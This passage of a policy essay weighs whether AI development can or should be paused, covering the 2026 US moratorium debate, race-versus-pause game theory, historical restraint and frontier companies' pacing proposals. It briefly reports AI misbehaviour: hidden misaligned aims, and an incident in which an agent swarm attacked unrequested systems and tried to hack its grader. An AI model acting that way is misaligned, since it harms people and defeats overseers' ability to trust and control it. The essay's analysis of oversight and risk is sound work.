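Dafoe also questions how much early work achieves. To steer technology, someone must find two workable paths, predict where each leads and persuade people with money to take the better one. Companies pay for much safety research anyway, because assistants that misbehave don't sell. Researchers worried about advanced AI helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Dafoe suggests that without any investment in safety, the market might have demanded a solution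 about two years later.

He still thinks safety research is a good bet, but would direct extra effort to problems that companies won't solve in time. His example is an AI system that has the wrong aims and hides them, which might become a serious problem only around the critical period. A public programme that pays for more reliable chatbots may duplicate what companies would have done, while work on deception by future systems is less likely to have a commercial sponsor. The argument gives no reason to study a pause, because its premise is that nobody can stop AI.

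### "We cannot have a moratorium"

The political form of the argument got a prominent test in September 2026, when Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, faced calls to bring members back from recess to pass a law. The four biggest AI laboratories had just endorsed slowing the development of their models. Johnson told CNN on 13 September that Congress should not impose "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). He also warned on CNN that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).

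Two days later, Johnson was blunter. "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," he told reporters, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge to China, with serious consequences for national security.

Like New Zealand's warning about being left behind, this is a claim about the harm a policy would cause, since Johnson was opposing something Congress might do. He assumed that losing the lead to China would be worse than the danger of keeping it. Whether that is true depends on how large the danger is. He accepted that safety measures should ensure AI "doesn't run away", but told Americans not to panic about the doomsday warnings.

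His other remarks are hard to reconcile with this argument. He said that companies were free to slow down, yet a voluntary slowdown by the leading American laboratories would help China as much as a compulsory one of the same length. He may have expected the companies to slow only a little. He may also have trusted them to judge the pace better than Congress, which he called "less qualified" than the people building the technology.

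Johnson also expected President Trump and President Xi to discuss AI at a meeting later that month, and thought they needed to "make commitments to one another", though he rejected a transnational regulator. But if the two leaders can make meaningful commitments, a joint slowdown might be possible, and the China argument applies only to a moratorium that the United States adopts alone.

He favoured some safeguards, such as independent auditors and transparency from developers, and said he would recall the House "if we had a solution". Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, cited the company chiefs' statements as a reason for Congress to slow development.

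### A game between two states

A small game shows when Johnson's argument works. Two states each decide whether to pause or race. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better. Each cell lists our payoff first and the rival's second.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| We race | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two states must each choose whether to race or pause AI development. If its rival pauses, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and nothing by pausing. Racing is better in either case, so both states race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because even a state that was certain its rival would pause would do better by racing. A Chinese industry expert interviewed in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real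 conflict* (Qi, 2026) attributed this motive to American companies, saying they "want others to slow down while they keep running".

Now suppose that racing by either state creates a risk of catastrophe for both. We can represent this by subtracting 2 from each state's payoff whenever at least one of them races.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| We race | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

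If the other state pauses, a state now does better by pausing too, which brings 3, than by racing, which brings 2. If the other state races, racing is still better, bringing −1 rather than −2, because the danger exists anyway and a state that pauses also loses the competition. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both states pause and one in which both race. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each state will pause if it is confident enough that the other will.

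The switch between the two games depends on the size of the subtraction, *d*. A state that races alone gets 4 − *d*, which is more than 3 only if *d* is below 1. When *d* is above 1, pausing becomes the best reply to a pause.

The same number determines how confident a state must be that its rival will pause before pausing is the better choice. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the rival pausing. On average, pausing brings 3*p* − *d*(1 − *p*) and racing brings 3*p* + 1 − *d*. The difference is *dp* − 1, so pausing is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/*d*. When *d* is 2, a state should pause if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. When *d* is 10, anything above a 10% chance is enough.

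In practice, *d* would be the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. If the loss were 20, a 4% chance would make *d* equal to 0.8, and racing would be the better choice whatever the other country did. A 10% chance would make *d* equal to 2, and a joint pause could hold. The size of the catastrophic risk therefore partly determines whether a race is unavoidable, and a government that skips the risk analysis cannot know whether its own race is. Any estimate would be rough, but a government that declares the race unavoidable without making one has in effect assumed that the danger is small.

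A state that fears the risk still can't bring about a pause by itself in this game. If its rival estimates *d* at 0.5, the rival will race whatever the first state does, and the first state's best reply is to race too. A pause requires the rival to believe the risk research as well, so governments have a reason to publish it and perhaps to do it jointly.

The game also makes one racer as dangerous as two. Rivalry might lead both states to cut corners, and the second racer would then add to the danger. If the loss is 2 with one racer and 4 with two, a state facing a racer gets −3 by racing and −2 by pausing, so it should pause even if the other state does not. A government that considers its own laboratories unusually careful would draw the opposite conclusion, because it would think the world safer with those laboratories in the lead.

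The payoff from racing alone is also disputed. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI knowledge leaks so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. It also argues that AI products show few of the network effects that would let an early leader keep a market. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers use claims of an arms race to justify lower safety standards for military systems. Adversaries could then exploit the weaknesses, leaving the United States worse off against China. If such problems brought the payoff from racing alone below 3, pausing would be the best response to a rival's pause even without any risk of catastrophe.

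### Whether talk of a race creates one

Rhetoric about an AI race may help bring one about. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated this rhetoric and an actual race as separate sources of danger. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real events, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing its ambition to lead. The risks they discussed include weaker safety and governance as competitors cut corners, and a higher chance of conflict. They also looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration.

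The mechanism is the same as in a bank run, Jedlička's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail even if its finances were sound. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection think the framing of AI as a race matters less for its accuracy than for its potential to fulfil itself and narrow political choices. Chatham House (2023) said that race language in strategies may be harmless at the planning stage, but that governments that feel they are racing could sidestep ethical limits when they carry out their plans.

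Some of the talk of an AI race comes from people with a commercial interest in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes large technology companies promoting a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The companies could still be right about China, but officials who hear the same claim from several of them shouldn't count it as several independent assessments.

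The two-state game shows when the objection applies. In the original version, rhetoric can't change the choice, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival intends. Once *d* is above 1, beliefs about the rival matter. Suppose that *d* is 2 and a rival government thinks there is a 60% chance that we will pause. It should pause. If our leaders then announce that they must win no matter what, and the rival's estimate drops to 40%, the rival should race, and our leaders will take this as proof that they were right.

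Realists in international relations would reply that rivals act on capabilities, whatever the rhetoric. In the neorealist view that Haym and Motin outline, states balance against threats. A Chinese planner can watch American companies build data centres and release stronger models, and would be foolish to ignore this because the wording of a strategy had changed. Rivals would also discount a government's public praise for a pause, because a government that meant to race would have every reason to offer it.

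This reply refutes the idea that kinder language alone would end a race. It is weaker against the idea that language helps to start or sustain one, because rhetoric helps to win the budgets and looser rules that produce capabilities. Dafoe's account is compatible with this second idea. He says that much of the effect of military competition comes through how people internalise the threat, and what they internalise depends partly on what their leaders and companies tell them.

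A rival also needs to know more than a country's capabilities. Satellite pictures of a data centre may show how fast the country is building, but not whether it would stop if others did. To judge that, the rival has to look at what the government has promised and prepared, and it has little reason to expect a pause from a government that has called stopping impossible.

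## The view that governments should keep the option to stop

A government that wants its rivals to believe it might pause AI development has to be able to do so. It must decide what work would stop, who would give the order, how inspectors would check that companies had obeyed, and what would allow the work to restart. No ministry could settle all that in the middle of a crisis, so people who hold this view want governments to prepare now, including some who don't think anyone should stop yet.

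The argument applies even to an official who doubts that a pause will ever be necessary. Preparation is worthwhile if the chance of needing a pause, multiplied by the benefit of being ready for one, is greater than the cost of preparing. A government that assumes nobody can stop AI puts that benefit at zero, so it sees even inexpensive preparation as a waste of money. The case for preparing therefore depends largely on whether restraint has ever worked and could work for AI.

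### Four kinds of restraint

A permanent ban on a technology requires indefinite enforcement. A timed pause, such as the six-month halt proposed in 2023, is easier to agree to, but it may end before anyone has solved the problem that prompted it.

A slower pace lets work continue and keeps most of the benefits. It is hard to verify, because inspectors may be able to see whether a training run is happening but can't see how fast the company would have gone without the agreement. A prepared pause changes nothing until a government uses it. It is the least demanding of the four options and the easiest to fake, because a plan that nobody could carry out looks much the same on paper as one that would work.

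Some proposals fall between these. A ban that ends once researchers have shown a system to be safe might last two years or forever, depending on what they find.

### Technologies that people left alone

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked why people who feared extinction from AI so rarely considered slowing it down. She described them as spending 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, then dismissing the idea of getting people not to build a dangerous one as too ambitious. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI research, though her first guess was "probably", and she wanted people to give the idea a decent amount of thought before ruling it out.

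She suspected that people treat any force as either overwhelming or worthless. They call a regulation useless if it would miss one dangerous project, and they count a pause that can't last forever as no delay at all, even though a five-year delay is much longer than none.

As historical evidence, Grace lists technologies that would probably have been valuable but that concerns about safety or ethics greatly slowed, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and gene drives. AI Impacts set up a page to collect more examples. Even where nobody objects, small obstacles can hold a technology back. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, yet nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing around 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

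The list also shows that restraint can do harm. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of those people a vaccine would have saved. A pause in AI could do similar harm if it held up medical research.

A government could study this objection in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-year pause would lead to a million deaths and that a catastrophe would kill a billion people. The pause would save lives on balance if it cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. A health ministry could estimate the deaths from a pause disease by disease. It could also estimate how much of AI's medical benefit would come from existing models, which hospitals could keep using if the pause covered only training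 new ones. The pause's effect on the probability of catastrophe is much harder to estimate.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas looked for more cases, and in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) he argued that people underestimate how common restraint is because weapons that states considered but never built get much less attention than those they built. Historians who do notice an abandoned project tend to assume that it could never have worked. Maas found that many people at the time had thought some of these technologies inevitable. He has also described a longlist of about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more analysis.

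They do need it, because some of Maas's examples are not restraint in any useful sense. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car to the masculine image of petrol engines, but the limits of the batteries must have mattered too. He also includes a ten-year programme on "machines that think" that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended in the early 1990s, but DARPA was only one funder, and other people went on to build much more capable machines.

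Maas's list of cases where restraint succeeded can't show how often it succeeds, because nobody has counted the dangerous technologies that states pursued to the end. But the list contains many exceptions to the claim that societies always build whatever is useful, and even one would be enough to refute it.

### Three cases in more detail

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because the altered bacteria might spread disease. The scientists gave up several months of work in one of the most promising new fields in biology. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for riskier experiments, and to keep a few experiments off limits. The pause held partly because few laboratories could do the work,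 many of them depended on public grants, and hardly anyone was making money from it yet. Officials later relaxed the rules when the feared harms did not appear.

This case resembles AI in that leading researchers in the field raised the alarm about their own work. It also shows that a pause can end, which people who fear a permanent halt tend to doubt. The commercial position is very different, because AI companies have customers and investors who would lose money from the first day of a pause.

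Restraint in human cloning and in genetic changes that children would inherit has lasted much longer. Countries gave up possible medical benefits and, as Grace points out, a possible way to make their populations more competitive. She adds that, to her knowledge, they did so without explicit coordination. A 1997 Council of Europe convention that forbids heritable changes to the human genome is an exception, but the United States and China have both held back without joining it. Widespread moral disgust probably explains more of the restraint than any treaty does. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of human embryos that became babies.

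Countries with very different politics can therefore reach the same rule separately, which is encouraging for AI. But the advantages of altering a population would take a generation to appear, while a new AI model can earn money within weeks. The rule also survived one illegal experiment in China, whereas the first violation of a ban on superintelligence might be the catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent.

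Nuclear weapons are the hardest test, because states gave up military power while facing real enemies. By Maas's count, governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa went furthest, building six bombs and then dismantling them. Treaties, inspections, expense and the protection of nuclear-armed allies all contributed to these decisions. Inspectors could also look for the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Large AI training runs have a similar physical requirement, since they need huge numbers of specialised chips.

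The states that gave up the bomb were behind the United States and the Soviet Union, which kept theirs. The history therefore offers more hope of stopping countries that join a race late than of stopping its leaders. But the leaders did leave particular weapons unbuilt, including a bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. American, British and Soviet programmes for spreading radioactive dust also ended. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be an agreement between leaders to avoid one kind of system while they continued to compete over the rest.

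Maas does not expect restraint to be easy for AI. Restraint was easier where a technology took many years to pay off and had no profitable uses along the way, where a single institution controlled the work, or where the public disliked the technology. AI mostly lacks these features, and he recommends restraint as a backup strategy.

### Calls to ban, slow down or get ready

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause, went much further in October 2025. It published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The prohibition would not cover ordinary AI products, which answers much of the objection about lost benefits. The statement did not specify how anyone would enforce the prohibition or who would decide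 that scientists had reached a consensus.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted society to have "the option to buy time", which makes this the clearest request so far for a prepared pause.

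The premise of this view is that the tools for stopping do not exist. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Anton Leicht and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace agree that the science of verification is young and that it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. The companies would first have to agree on what to measure. They could limit the capabilities of models, the computing power used for research, or the share of their resources spent on new systems rather than existing ones. Each limit would need different inspectors with different access.

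The objection that a pause could not be verified is the one a government could study most thoroughly in advance. It could ask one team to hide a large training run and another to find it, then publish how often the second team succeeded. A government could do this research without wanting a pause, and even a poor result would be useful because it would give officials a checkable reason to reject one.

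Two months later, Amodei went further than the employees' statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though without halting training. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was a recent incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

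His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned how dangerous models would behave by studying the weak ones available then. It would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a government should prepare for a pause before it needs one and think hard about when to use it, because it could waste the time by stopping too early and may be unable to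 stop if it waits too long.

Others think Amodei asks for far too little. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He would stop the car rather than ease off the accelerator, as Amodei would.

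The central disagreement is about how long safety research will take. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small will require many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably can't make the risk that small without an international agreement. If the research takes only a year or two, a slowdown by American companies might be enough. Government scientists could study this question, although they would be estimating how long it takes to solve a problem that nobody has solved yet.

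In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This commitment is weak because outsiders can't tell what evidence would lead the company to stop.

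### Who would hold the brake

Coordinated slowing could help the companies that are already ahead. Amodei presents it as a way to gain time without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and a smaller competitor might reasonably see that as a plan to preserve the current ranking. Whoever held the power to stop development could also use it for political ends. A president could use it against a company that had criticised the government, or spare one that had not.

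Amodei's proposed legislation would let the government block dangerous models, before release and inside a company, under a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects disputed judgement calls under any process because people know so little about how to assess these risks. He still supports the power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

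Governments could prepare for this objection by writing the rules before they know who will benefit. A law could require the government to publish its reasons for each order to stop, let courts review the order, and make it expire unless the legislature renews it. Officials have long experience with such safeguards from emergency powers and drug regulation. It is harder for them to study whether a pause would keep today's leading companies permanently ahead, because that depends on which companies use the time best.

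Competition law creates a separate difficulty, because rival companies that agree to limit what they develop may be breaking it. Leicht notes that the president might be able to use it to stop them from coordinating. Government lawyers could settle whether such agreements are legal at any time, at very little cost. Leicht also points out that not every leading developer supports slowing down, and that if even one refuses, almost as much of the danger remains. Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law could deal with that company.

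### What one company's delay bought

In the same November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects it from theft, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

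The AI Futures Project's model suggests that this delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic stopped one training run but continued its other research, which included most of the work that leads to dangerous capabilities.

Amodei has also promised that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how such a wait would affect when superintelligence arrives. Its figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, as Lifland's do, so they do not independently confirm his.

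| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
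| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The waiting periods achieve more because they apply again to each new model. They still fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock explain that while a company waits to use its newest model, its researchers keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

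Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since Anthropic gave up a large part of any lead it had over its competitors while the world gained a few days. A company acting alone will usually give up a lot for little extra time, which is a good reason for governments to hold the option to stop. But the estimate doesn't show that a pause can't work, since nobody paused the research. It also leaves out whatever Anthropic's staff did to make the next model safer, which was the purpose of the delay.

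### Beijing's reply and the September summit

Grace points out that if America would slow down but for its fear of China, as some argue, then Beijing could propose that both countries slow down and expect Washington to agree. But in September 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", as Leicht and Singer report. Singer attributes this partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy, and thinks the position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Amodei's plan also gave Beijing grounds for suspicion, since he wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking China's cooperation.

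Racing isn't always the best response to a rival that refuses to slow down. In the two-state game, a state should race if it is sure that its rival will. But Grace built a different model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and one side's safety work partly protects the other. In one of her examples, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and half the value of one side's safety work carries over to the rival. Putting everything into safety is still the best choice for the other side. It will certainly lose the race, but its work will make the winner's system half as safe as it could be. Grace says her models probably aren't very good and that the answer changes with the numbers. The result also depends on the rival using the safety research.

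Lifland proposes that the United States test China's intentions by pausing AI research as soon as possible, to show that it is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. A failed trial would use up part of America's lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American progress stopped completely while Chinese progress continued, a three-month trial would use up at least a quarter of that lead and perhaps half or more. Intelligence agencies could measure the lead beforehand and tell ministers how long a trial it would allow, but they could not predict whether China would accept the offer.

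President Trump and President Xi met in Washington later that month. Their agreement was more modest than the mutual commitments Speaker Johnson had wanted. The two governments would set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The announcements included no limit on development.

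The two governments published different names for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The Chinese version, presented alongside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference may be only stylistic, but two states that wanted to restrict superintelligence in the narrower sense would need to agree on a definition.

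An incident channel could still become part of a pause option. A government is most likely to want an emergency halt after something has gone badly wrong, and it would then need a quick way to tell its rival what happened and propose that both stop. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments also plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models, which might help them agree on what counts as dangerous. The talks had not yet taken place by 17 November, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what either side would do after an alert.

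## What counts across many strategies show

If inevitability language closes off choices, national AI strategies that use it should mention a pause or non-adoption less often than strategies that avoid it. If expecting AI is a reason to prepare for it, strategies that use such language should analyse catastrophic risk at least as often as those that don't. Testing either prediction requires a count across many countries, and nobody appears to have published one. Researchers have counted other features of these strategies, and their methods are a useful guide for such a count.

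### What researchers have counted

Faveri and Bhasin coded their 74 strategies, dated 2017 to 2025, by hand. They read each one to build a list of recurring goals, approaches and principles, then reread them all, marking each item present or absent and copying out the words that justified each code. They found support for national AI research in 71 strategies, ethical use of AI in 68, building national capacity in 61 and becoming an AI leader in 59. Human rights was a goal in only 23, and fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation.

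None of these counts covers a pause, catastrophic risk or non-adoption. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that future coding could add AI safety frameworks, which newer strategies emphasise more. A score of 1 in their data can also mean little, since nearly every government endorses ethical AI but fewer than 35 of the strategies include respect for human dignity among their principles.

A theme that almost every strategy shares is also of little use for comparison. If inevitability language were as common as support for research, 71 of the 74 strategies would use it, leaving only three to compare them with.

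In *How countries write their AI futures* (LSE Business Review, 2026), Antoine and Chalmers compared the latest flagship AI strategies of 56 countries. They scored each text on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring doesn't rely on keywords, so two strategies can score alike while using different vocabulary. They used the eight scores to build two broader measures. The first weighs ethics and regulation against growth and innovation. The second measures how much a text stresses delivery, such as public services and data infrastructure.

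The strategies fell into four clusters that do not match the usual division into American, European and Chinese models. The United States shared a cluster with Britain, Brazil, Bangladesh and Sweden, and China with India, Japan and Estonia. France and Germany were in the largest cluster, along with Saudi Arabia and New Zealand. Five countries, including Finland and the United Arab Emirates, formed a cluster whose strategies engage only lightly with any of the themes.

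Bareis and Katzenbach found the same assumption of inevitability in all four countries they studied, yet those countries fall into three different clusters in Antoine and Chalmers's study. The two studies used different documents, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a government's priorities for AI are a poor guide to whether it treats AI as inevitable. Similarly, New Zealand's strategy calls AI adoption "essential" but falls in a cluster labeled "Balanced (Ethics + Regulation)".

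A study of narratives should come closer to capturing the inevitability assumption. In *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence*, Guenduez and Mettler (2023) looked for common narratives in the AI policies of 33 countries and found six, whose prominence varied over time and between countries. They also found that governments wanted to act as enablers, leaders or regulators of AI. Another version of their abstract adds a fourth role, user of AI. They completed the work by June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and the public calls to pause AI development that followed.

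Guenduez and Mettler used structural topic modelling, a statistical method that sorts words into topics by which words tend to occur together. The model treats every document as a mixture of topics. Suppose a strategy is 90% an economic topic, in which "risk" makes up 0.1% of the words, and 10% a safety topic, in which it makes up 3%. The expected share of "risk" in the whole text is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3%, or 0.39%. In practice, the method starts with the words and estimates the topics and the mixture from them. The "structural" part lets the mixture vary with facts about the document, such as its year and country. Researchers still have to choose how many topics to look for and decide what each one means, and Guenduez and Mettler combined the model with their own reading of the narratives.

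*Analysing AI-policy narratives*, the project page, explains that the project used machine learning because there was too much text for people to process. Its stated aim was to discover the rhetoric that governments use "to either belittle the risks or exalt the opportunities of AI", and the project's article reports both kinds. It is unclear from this aim how the project would have classified a government that described a serious risk and took it seriously.

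### The missing term

In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, a 2025 paper from the Athens University of Economics and Business, Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues examined official AI documents from 11 countries and the EU, along with texts from international bodies. They report that none of the countries' documents addresses artificial general intelligence (AGI), the finding that sounds most relevant to catastrophic risk.

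Koundouri and colleagues offer two explanations for the absence of the term "AGI". Lawmakers may think existing laws are adequate, or that special laws will be necessary only once AGI exists. A third possibility is that officials discuss similar systems under another name, such as "frontier AI". Koundouri and colleagues conclude only that the term does not appear, not that nobody addresses the issue. They also acknowledge that AGI has no consistent working definition, which makes it hard to judge whether current policies deal with it.

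The documents include laws and guidelines as well as strategies, so the result is not a finding about 12 national AI strategies. Koundouri and colleagues searched them for ten keywords, including "risk", "safe" and "privacy", and divided each count by the document's length. China's percentages are all multiples of about 0.046%, which fits a document of about 2,160 words in which "risk" appears once. A text that short could easily omit AGI for lack of space. Russia is missing from the keyword table.

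The other half of the study counted academic papers from 1980 to 2025 in OpenAlex, a large research database. It found 1,015 on AGI and 1,639 on AI law, and the United States produced the most of each. So American researchers were writing about AGI, while the American documents in the sample did not mention it. Koundouri and colleagues are encouraged that the literature on AI law is growing faster, but a paper on AI law may have nothing to do with AGI.

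### The nearest thing to a count of catastrophic risk

The best available figures cover one country and mostly concern documents other than strategies. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* classified 684 American federal documents, including proposed and enacted laws, executive orders and agency guidance. A document counted as having "good coverage" of a risk only if it described specific measures against that risk, typically in a paragraph or more. These are some of the results.

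| Type of risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

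Fewer than 6% of the documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to loss of control, and about 1.5% cover it well. This is consistent with the idea that something is crowding it out. But environmental harm is mentioned just as often and covered in even less detail, and dangerous capabilities come up more often than discrimination, so catastrophic risk as a whole is not the most neglected subject in this collection.

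The categories are too broad to support a firmer conclusion. One combines ordinary cyberattacks with weapons that could kill millions of people. Adding up the rows would not give a total for catastrophic risk, because the same document can appear in several rows. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents. The researchers chose it after comparing several models with human experts on six documents, which is a small test for a subject that comes up as rarely as loss of control.

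The list consists of risks, so it has no category for pausing development or choosing not to adopt AI. Measuring how often American documents include those policies would require a new count. The same is true for African strategies, because *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* rates how prominent safety is in each strategy but does not measure either option separately.

### What a count can miss

A keyword search doesn't account for how a word is used. It would count New Zealand's warning about the "risk" of being left behind as attention to risk, although the warning is an argument for moving faster. It would also count Speaker Johnson's rejection of a moratorium as a mention of a pause.

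Documents can use a word equally often even when their policies are very different. In Koundouri and colleagues' table, "risk" makes up 0.885% of the words in both the Australian documents and the EU's AI Act. Australia's approach was voluntary, while the EU's law is binding and bans some uses of AI.

Searches also miss subjects that go by other names. For example, a strategy could let a minister suspend a dangerous system without using the word "pause". Topic models handle varied vocabulary better but are bad at finding rare subjects. A 100-word paragraph on losing control of AI would be 0.5% of a 20,000-word strategy, and the model would probably fold it into a general topic about risk. Standard topic models also ignore word order, so they treat "we will pause, not race" and "we will race, not pause" as identical.

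Human readers can avoid these mistakes only if their codes let them record how a strategy treats an option. If they just score 1 or 0 for whether a strategy mentions a pause, one that dismisses the idea in half a sentence gets the same score as one that sets out who would order a pause and when. The dismissal is still worth recording because it shows that someone considered the option.

### A gap that disappears

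Even if researchers solved all these problems and found that strategies with inevitability language were less likely to mention a pause, they would not have shown crowding out. The following invented figures show why.

Of the 38 strategies with inevitability language, 7 (18%) mention a pause, compared with 7 of the 22 strategies (32%) without it. Splitting the strategies by whether the country has a broad AI law changes this result.

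| | With inevitability language | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Country has a broad AI law | 4 of 8 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Country has no such law | 3 of 30 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| All strategies | 7 of 38 (18%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |

Whatever language they use, half the strategies from countries with a law mention a pause, compared with a tenth of those from countries without one. The gap in the bottom row arises only because 8 of the 38 countries in the first group have a law, compared with 12 of the 22 in the second. Each group's overall rate is 10% plus 40 percentage points multiplied by its share of countries with a law, which gives 18% for the first group and 32% for the second.

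A country that has already legislated on AI would plausibly be more comfortable discussing limits on it and less inclined to describe it as unstoppable. If so, the law is a confounder, because both habits come from the country's approach to regulation. Removing the inevitability language from its strategy would then not add any pause options.

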